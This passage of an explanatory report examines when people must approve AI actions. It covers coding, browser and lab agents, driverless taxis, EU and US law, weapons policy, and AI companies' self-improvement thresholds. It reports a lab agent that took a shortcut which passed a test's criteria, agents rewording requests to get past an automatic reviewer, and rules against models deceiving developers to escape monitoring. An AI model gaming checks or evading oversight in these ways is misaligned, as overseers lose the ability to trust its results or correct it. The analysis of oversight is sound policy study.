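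This puts the user in the loop for the purchase and on the loop for the browsing before it. The launch announcement gave no deadline for answering a request. If she doesn't respond, the agent shouldn't buy or send anything, though the price may change or the reservation may no longer be available. Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, was stricter on sensitive sites such as email, where it paused if the user became inactive or moved to another page.

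Deciding which actions are consequential is difficult. Clicking "continue" may open another form on one website and place an order on another, and the agent has to predict the result before it clicks.

Developers can avoid some of this difficulty with simpler rules. In Codex, visiting a new website needs approval, and OpenAI sends the user any request to operate a desktop application, even when she has turned on automatic review. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a choice between having the system always ask and letting it read information without asking. Rules like these are easier to apply than a judgement about consequences, but an agent can still do a lot of damage on a website that the user has already approved.

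### Driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has remote staff who can help when a car's software cannot determine what to do. For example, if traffic cones make it unclear which lane is closed, the car can send a question and its camera views to a staff member, who can answer, mark a lane as closed or suggest a path. This input is only advisory, and the software still controls the steering and brakes.

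The staff member is in the loop only if the car waits for her answer. If the car can proceed without it, she is neither a gate nor a switch, because her input is optional and she isn't supervising the rest of the journey. How long she has to answer depends on the traffic. A car stopped at a quiet kerb can wait for minutes, while one stopped in a junction may block other vehicles within seconds.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for human confirmation first. Many cars sent requests at once, and Waymo said afterwards that the backlog had delayed responses and contributed to congestion. Waymo presumably had enough staff for ordinary days, when cars run into trouble at different times, but a single cause can make a whole fleet need help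 at once.

### AI in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests how well coding agents perform ordinary laboratory tasks. The team sets a task, runs the agent without watching it continuously, and then examines its output and logs. Team members are therefore out of the loop during the run and on the loop afterwards, when they can reject a result before anyone relies on it. The review has no deadline, and if nobody does it, a result that meets the test's criteria counts as a success.

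In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent got the answer.

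Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, had a quick check for this kind of analysis, which was to plot the positions of the left and right legs. They should alternate when a fly walks, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong.

The check is a good one because it takes seconds and draws on what a biologist knows about flies, but it can't catch every error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the legs still alternate, but each label describes the wrong moment.

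The team also debated how much of the method to specify beforehand. Detailed instructions leave the agent less room for error, and it did slightly better with them in one small experiment. But someone has to know the method well enough to write the instructions, and in a test, they can give away so much that the agent's success is little evidence of its ability.

### Four design choices

| System | Person's position | Time to respond | If nobody responds |
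|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, manual approval | In the loop | Usually no fixed limit | The action waits |
| Coding agent, automatic approval | On the loop for most actions | Until the action takes effect; two minutes for critical deletions in Claude Code | The agent carries on; Claude Code refuses critical deletions |
| Browser agent | In the loop for purchases and messages | No stated deadline | The agent doesn't buy or send |
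| Driverless taxi | Adviser, and in the loop only if the car waits | Seconds to minutes, depending on traffic | The car decides for itself or stays where it is |
| Laboratory agent | On the loop, through later review | Until someone relies on the result | The result stands |

The most natural basis for deciding when to ask for approval is whether an action can be undone. Anthropic had Claude assess 998,481 individual uses of tools by agents built on its public service, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Asking about those alone would eliminate nearly all the prompts. But whether an action can be undone can depend on timing. The change to the data filter, for example, is easy to undo only until the next training run starts.

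The time available matters most for a person on the loop. In the same study, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and Anthropic found that each instruction set off around ten actions on average. That leaves little time to read an action, understand it and interrupt. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. During those turns, the user had plenty of time overall but had to be paying attention at the right moment.

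More information doesn't necessarily help her. Passi and Singh describe a test in which a team of five agents had to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The answer was two words long, but the agents' 90 messages came to 7,230 words, or about half an hour's reading. Like Sterz and colleagues, Passi and Singh argue that the power to intervene is of little use without understanding. Developers tend to build the means to intervene first, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear account of an agent's work. Judging by Ryo's plot, a better approach is to show the few signs that would look wrong to someone who knows the subject.

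When nobody answers an approval request, the default should depend on whether doing nothing is safe. Refusing to delete a folder does little harm, but a taxi that stops in a junction blocks traffic. Even a safe refusal can leave an agent idle all night, which gives people a reason to switch the checks off. Letting the agent look for another approach avoids some of these delays. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the automatic reviewer's refusals. OpenAI also stops the run after repeated refusals, so that the agent can't keep rewording a request until the reviewer accepts it.

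## Which laws and agreements require a human decision?

Very few laws make an AI system wait for a person's decision. Most rules cited as putting a human in the loop require only that someone can step in, or that the person affected can ask for a human afterwards. The exceptions cover narrow subjects, such as refusals to pay for someone's medical care.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed oversight rules. They apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

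Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do. Take a recruiter whose software scores job applicants from 0 to 100:

- **Understand:** she knows what the system can and can't do (for example, that it handles career breaks badly) and can spot when it malfunctions.
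- **Resist automation bias:** she remains aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output.
- **Interpret:** she knows whether a score of 70 is a probability, a percentile or something else.
- **Override:** she can ignore or reverse a score, or decide not to use the system at all.
- **Stop:** she can halt the system with a stop button or something similar, and it comes to rest in a safe state.

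Nothing in the list requires the software to wait for her to use these abilities. Software that sends out rejections automatically could satisfy Article 14 if she watches a dashboard and can reverse them. So a human on the loop is usually enough. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, which might justify an approval gate for a dangerous system, but the Article leaves that judgement to the companies and whoever enforces the law.

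The automation bias requirement is the weakest of the five because the overseer only has to be able to "remain aware" of the bias, and someone who is aware of it can still approve everything. A paragraph in the training manual might be enough to comply.

Article 14 requires human verification before action in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people have separately verified it.

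How much a second checker helps depends on how "separately" the two people judge the match. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one in ten false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm only one in a hundred. But they are comparing the same two faces, and a resemblance that fools one may well fool the other. If the second checker accepts half of the false matches that fooled the first, one in twenty false matches gets through. Letting the second person see the first person's answer would presumably make this worse.

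The rule also exempts uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where two checks are considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### The organisation that uses the system

A provider can build an override button, but the deployer, the organisation using the system, decides who operates it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. These requirements cover the authority and much of the understanding that overseers need for their role to be more than nominal. The Article sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload, although "support" could arguably include both.

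Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used according to the instructions. They must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

Police face extra limits when they run biometric identification on recorded material to find a particular suspect. Except for some initial identifications, they must ask a judge or a suitable administrative authority for authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, so the search may already have happened when the request is reviewed. If the request is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They also can't rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

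None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 EU amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original deadline for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company that installs hiring software in November 2027 and leaves the design alone might never have to comply. This seems a strange incentive, since it rewards companies for not updating their software.

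### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

An organisation may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

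Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the obvious way around it is to involve a person. If an employee has to click "refuse" after the computer recommends refusal, a person has made the decision, at least formally. The most important judgment on this problem is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after a German credit agency.

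A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. The agency calculates a score, the probability that a person will repay, by comparing that person with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

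The Court rejected that argument. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and software alone had produced this one. The score also met the condition on effect, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse almost all consumers who apply for a loan with an insufficient score. So the score was itself an automated decision, even though someone at the bank formally decided on the loan afterwards.

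One reason for reading the law this way was that OQ could otherwise have been left without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA could have withheld one on the grounds that it had made no decision. The bank had made the decision but couldn't have explained the score, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court also held that Article 22, though worded as a right, is a prohibition, so it applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

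The score fell under Article 22 because lenders relied on it so heavily. The Court treated producing the score, an earlier step in which no person was involved, as the legally important decision. It left the bank's own decision alone and did not examine how long the bank's staff spent on each file or what they understood. The case therefore does not quite establish that a rubber stamp never counts as human involvement, although people sometimes read it that way.

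That test is sensible, but it has the same weakness as judging users of coding agents by their approval rates. If a score is usually right, even a careful loan officer will nearly always agree with it.

British law addresses the person's contribution more directly. In the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The text leaves "meaningful" undefined, but anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

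### A refused loan under both laws

Suppose that in 2028 Lena applies to her bank for a €10,000 loan. That spring, the bank began using new credit-scoring software, which it bought from another company and runs itself. The software gives her a score of 41 out of 100, below the bank's cutoff of 50. A loan officer sees the score, clicks "refuse" and moves on to the next application. The score is low because the bank's data include an unpaid phone bill from another woman with the same name.

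Under the GDPR, the dispute would be about whether the refusal was solely automated, since it clearly affects Lena significantly. The bank will argue that a loan officer was involved. Lena's lawyer will ask how often officers depart from the score, and might learn that they refused 495 of the last 500 applicants below the cutoff. SCHUFA involved two companies and this case involves one, so the Court's concern that people could lose protection when one company scores them and another decides doesn't apply. But software alone calculated the score, and the score almost entirely determined the result, which is the situation the Court described, so the bank would be unwise to rely on the officer's click.

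If Article 22 applies, the bank needs an exception, and it will probably argue that automation was necessary for entering into the contract. Lena can reply that automation wasn't necessary because a person could have read her application. The European Commission has proposed allowing the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision, which would settle this argument in the bank's favour. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on the wider package on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations with the other EU institutions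 would follow, so the wording could still change before Lena applies.

Whether the bank relies on a contract or on consent, she can demand that a person look at the case, and she can explain that the phone bill isn't hers and contest the refusal. She can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the score, without which she might never find out about the bill.

The AI Act also applies to this loan refusal, but it imposes different duties. Its rules for high-risk systems apply because the system assesses credit and went into service after December 2027. The software company must design the system so that the loan officer can understand, question and override a score. The bank must assign oversight to someone competent who has the authority to lend to an applicant who scores 41, and it must tell Lena that it uses such a system. If the bank follows the internal governance rules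 in financial services law, that counts as meeting the Act's duty to monitor the system.

The bank could do all of this and still refuse Lena because of another woman's phone bill. The officer could override the score but had no reason to, because she couldn't tell from the 41 that it was wrong. The GDPR is more likely to correct this mistake because it gives a say to Lena, the one person who knows the bill isn't hers. But she has to complain first, and many people in her position would probably just try another bank.

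### American rules on medical coverage and consumers

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected credit applicants to specific reasons, which could help someone like Lena discover the mistake, but not to a human decision. The clearest American rules requiring a human decision are in health insurance.

California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI system or other algorithm deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, can make that decision. Federal rules set a similar requirement for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover about half of the people in the public programme for older Americans. Before a plan refuses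 a service as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. The government tightened that requirement for coverage from 2024, and later guidance confirmed that plans could use algorithms to assist with decisions if they followed the rules on considering each patient's circumstances.

These rules are real approval gates, because an insurer can't lawfully refuse treatment on medical grounds unless a doctor has looked at the file. They apply only to refusals, so software can approve a claim without a doctor seeing it. That seems a good use of doctors' limited attention. A wrong refusal can damage a patient's health, which is much harder for her to bear than it is for an insurer to lose money on a wrong approval.

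But a required human approval can be very quick. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, using a system that let them spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. This was before the Californian law, which would require the doctor to consider the individual patient's circumstances but sets no minimum time for doing so. The law also requires insurers to review the software's performance periodically, but not to check how often doctors catch its mistakes.

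California's privacy regulator has also written rules for automated decisions about consumers in areas such as jobs, housing and education. From 1 January 2027, businesses that already use the technology must tell people about it and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

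The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is one of the better legal definitions of a human in the loop because it requires the person to analyse the output as well as be able to act on it. But a business with such a person in place avoids these rules altogether, so an employer might find it cheaper to document that a manager "analysed" each applicant's score than to run an opt-out system. A regulator would have trouble telling whether the manager had analysed the scores properly or just documented them well.

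Both Californian measures face some political risk. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not itself repeal a state law.

### Weapons and "appropriate" judgment

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was substantially revised in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive neither bans weapons from choosing their own targets nor requires a person to approve each attack, though many people think it does one or the other.

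The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials normally have to review such weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them, although some defensive systems are exempt and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The weapons must also be tested under realistic conditions, and operators need training and controls they can readily understand.

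In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances. It added that judgment over the use of force requires broader human involvement in how, when, where and why people use the weapon, but not manual control of it.

For example, a commander might launch a drone to destroy enemy radars in a certain area over the next two hours. She has judged that any radar in that area is a lawful target and that civilians are unlikely to be nearby. The drone finds a radar and attacks it without further human approval. The commander made an important decision, but nobody was in the loop for the strike itself. If she couldn't call the drone back, nobody was on the loop either.

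There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. A ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and waiting for human approval would make them useless. But the same word also covers a drone hunting for vehicles in a town. The directive's safeguards therefore depend heavily on the officials who conduct the reviews, and the public sees little of their work.

### Nuclear weapons and the November 2026 talks

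American nuclear policy is more definite. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such joint statement by the leaders of the United States and China. It was a political commitment with no means of verification, and creating one would be very hard because neither country is likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command systems.

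The joint statement was also narrower than the American policy, because it covered the decision to launch and not the information behind it. If an AI system wrongly concluded that missiles were on their way, a president with ten minutes to respond would still control the decision, but the system would have supplied most of the reasons for it. The 2022 policy at least addresses that danger by including the word "informing".

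Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

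Without a written agreement, each government can interpret "involved" as it prefers and change its interpretation later. If the commander who launched the drone counts as involved in the attack on the radar, Bessent's version might require no change to American policy. If a person has to approve each strike, his version would rule out weapons that Directive 3000.09 permits.

### Powers without a test

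Nearly all of these rules concern decisions that people make with AI, such as whether to lend money, treat a patient or fire an employee. They don't apply to the engineer in the earlier example, whose agent proposes a faulty change to a data filter. Article 14 concerns a high-risk system while it is in use, and by then the model has already learned from the leaked test questions. Other rules do cover AI companies' internal work, although Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most initiatives for managing the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary.

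The rules also mostly describe the overseer's position, powers and qualifications, and rarely require checks on whether she catches mistakes. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but contains no measure of effectiveness. The AI Act has a separate duty on staff training, but under the 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies need not guarantee any particular level of AI literacy in any individual. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests, but mainly of the weapon.

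Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks this omission makes many of the rules worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions that are solely automated, some stress that an official can override the algorithm, and others demand that the human input be meaningful. Green argued that all of them assume people can do something that the evidence suggests they mostly can't, which is to notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it. (How well people catch AI mistakes is a large subject in itself.)

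Green argues that requiring human oversight fails as a safeguard and makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency that would normally have to defend a dubious algorithm can answer that a human makes the final decision. The rule also shifts blame for failures from the people who bought or built the system to front-line workers. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before going ahead.

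Defenders of the rules can reasonably reply that a human decision has purposes besides catching errors unprompted. When Lena contests her refusal, the reviewer doesn't have to stay alert through hundreds of routine files, because she has told him which file is wrong and why. Under the Californian law, a doctor who wrongly refuses treatment could lose their licence. The AI Act also does not rely on oversight alone, since Article 14 treats it as a way to deal with risks that may remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements.

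This answers part of Green's argument. It works well for the right to contest a decision, and fairly well for the medical rules if the doctor has time to read the file. It works much less well for an overseer who watches a stream of outputs and can press a stop button, the arrangement most compatible with Article 14. It also doesn't address his point about legitimacy, because a bank can advertise its human reviewers even if they have never corrected a score.

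Under Green's remedy, the bank can keep human decisions but must check them. It could mix some applications with known errors into its loan officers' work and count how many they wrongly approve or refuse. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 explicitly requires the bank to measure this.

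## What rules require human approval inside AI companies?

The laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the EU don't require a person to approve the steps by which one AI system helps build the next. They mostly require companies to publish safety policies and report risks. Some companies require a senior person's approval for major decisions, but under policies they wrote themselves and can change.

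### The Beijing statement

The most direct rule on human approval has no legal force. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on it at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in March 2024. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems that are at least as capable. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

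The rule requires both approval, meaning that a person agrees to the improvement, and assistance, meaning that a person takes part in making it. An AI system that designed its successor alone and then got permission to build it would still break the rule.

The statement doesn't specify how much approval is enough. Read strictly, it requires a person to agree to every change that makes the next model better, including the change to the data filter. Read loosely, it allows one signature at the start of a training run to cover everything that agents did to prepare for it. It also doesn't require the approver to understand what she is approving.

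Another red line partly makes up for that. Under it, no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. Without this rule, a person could approve a new system based on evidence that the old one had distorted.

The signatories wanted governments to register large training runs and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. None of the laws described below goes that far.

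### Anthropic's threshold

Companies' safety frameworks set a threshold for automated AI research and describe what the company will do when it reaches that threshold, rather than requiring approval for each improvement. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic can reach its threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", for which three things must be true:

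- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it sustained without that help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress if it continues.

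Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. These gains multiply from year to year, so a company has doubled its pace when it achieves an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

The comparison with the fastest earlier rate matters if progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose a company's best earlier pace was ninefold a year, but good ideas have become harder to find and people alone would now manage only threefold. If AI brings the company back to ninefold, it has doubled the pace, because the company makes two years' worth of threefold progress in one (3 × 3 = 9). But the company hasn't crossed the threshold, because ninefold is no faster than before. Anthropic clarified this in July, reasoning that such a trend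 might continue without speeding up.

That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it makes the threshold a poor measure of how much people still decide. In this example, AI contributes as much to the year's progress as people do, and the result would be the same if nobody had reviewed any of the AI's work.

Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and researchers elsewhere doubt that anyone can do it well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One of the 25 said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about.

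### Who approves, and what has to follow

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. Every three to six months, its experts write a Risk Report, which other staff criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must approve the report and have the final say on any development or release plans that follow from it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve the report.

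This requires approval from two identifiable people, but they approve an assessment of the company's overall risk rather than the individual changes that agents make.

When Anthropic determines that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff can use the model in the meantime. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on a review before internal deployment. It also lists reviews of proposed code changes among the measures that can block a model's actions.

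The policy doesn't require Anthropic to keep those code reviews. Anthropic promises to maintain the safeguards described in a Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes to them. It also promises to try hard to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase risk. It could therefore stop human code review if it disclosed the change and believed that something else worked just as well.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop either. It plans to respond with ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and what it calls "eyes on everything". This means logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. The faulty filter change would leave a record, and an AI system might flag it, but nobody would have to read the change before the next training run. The policy mentions code review only in its recommendations for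 the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. The company was still "evaluating the implications".

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an earlier, stricter version of the policy pledged Anthropic to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. The current policy commits it to delaying development in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their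 precautions.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that a company that paused alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about such constraints was better than commitments the company wouldn't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The honesty is welcome, but the new commitments will rarely apply, because both depend on detailed knowledge of competitors that Anthropic concedes it will often lack.

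The company can still choose to delay a release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The pause protects the public from misuse of those models, but it does not by itself stop Anthropic's staff from using them to build the next ones.

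### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

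At the Critical level, OpenAI would expect a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, to take four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A company that took ten weeks would have doubled its speed. That could be enough to cross Anthropic's threshold, but the company would have to get down to four weeks to cross OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because the companies measure progress from different starting points.

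OpenAI's written policy sets stricter consequences. At the High level, it requires stronger security. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development, even for a model OpenAI has no plans to release, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides.

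How long such a halt would last depends on what safeguards OpenAI considers good enough. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on an online forum, objects that the framework never defines the safeguards a Critical model needs. It also points out that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, for biological and cyberattack capabilities but not for self-improvement. The lack of a definition seems more serious, because even if an outside evaluator established that a model had crossed the threshold, OpenAI could still decide what it had to do next.

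OpenAI made this kind of judgement about cyberattacks in August 2026, when it restricted its Astra model. The company ran the tests, concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and chose the remedy itself.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two thresholds for AI research. A model crosses the first if the company's use of it has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. It crosses the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The word "substantially" leaves much more room for interpretation than Anthropic's threshold of a doubling.

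When a model reaches one of these thresholds, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, and a governance body inside the company reviews it before release. The 2025 version extended this process to large-scale internal deployment. That is the right point for a review, because an agent can affect the next model as soon as the company's own researchers start using it. But the reviewers work for Google, and they approve the use of a model as a whole rather than its individual actions.

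### What the law requires for internal models

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. It requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews those risks when deciding whether to use a model extensively internally.

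Developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public has no right to see these summaries. Developers must also report certain serious incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

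California's law is one of the few that deal directly with internal models, but it requires reports and leaves approval decisions to the company. A developer that let agents merge every change without human review would not break the law for that reason alone, unless the developer had committed to such review in its framework.

This means a company that promises human approval in the framework could be fined for skipping it. But companies can put their legal commitments in one document and their broader policies in another. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices meet Californian and EU requirements, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's requirements outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Courts may therefore be unable to enforce an approval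 requirement that appears only in the voluntary document.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in early 2026 brought it close to the Californian law, including in how it treats internal use, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The amendments also removed the original bill's ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have given the state grounds to oppose a deployment, though it would not have required human approval. Illinois has also enacted a law in this area, Public Act 104-0538.

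The EU's AI Act is harder to apply to a model that never leaves the company. It generally doesn't cover research and development before a model goes on the market. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the beginning, also suggest that a model doesn't count as being on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and if nobody's rights are affected.

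An agent that writes most of the code for a company's next commercial model may well be essential to a product, but the company could argue that the product is the finished model and the agent is only a tool. The text allows both readings, which is unfortunate because such agents now do so much of the work.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. For the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk", signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Of all these rules, this comes closest to an approval requirement, because someone at the company must make that judgement before work continues. Each company sets its own criteria for "acceptable", and the judgement concerns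 the model's overall risks.

| Rule | Trigger | What people must do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | An AI system copies or improves itself | Approve and assist | None |
| Anthropic's policy | A Risk Report is due; further steps if AI doubles the pace of progress or could replace research staff | Two senior officers approve the report; outside experts review some reports | Voluntary |
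| OpenAI's framework | A model reaches High or Critical for self-improvement | Leaders decide on safeguards, and halt development at Critical until they have specified adequate ones | Voluntary |
| Google DeepMind's framework | AI substantially speeds up progress or could automate a research team | A governance body reviews a safety case | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | A large developer trains a frontier model | Publish and follow a framework; report on internal use | Binding |
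| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Binding from January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | A model poses systemic risk | Judge the risks acceptable before continuing | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show compliance with binding duties |

### Letting outsiders in

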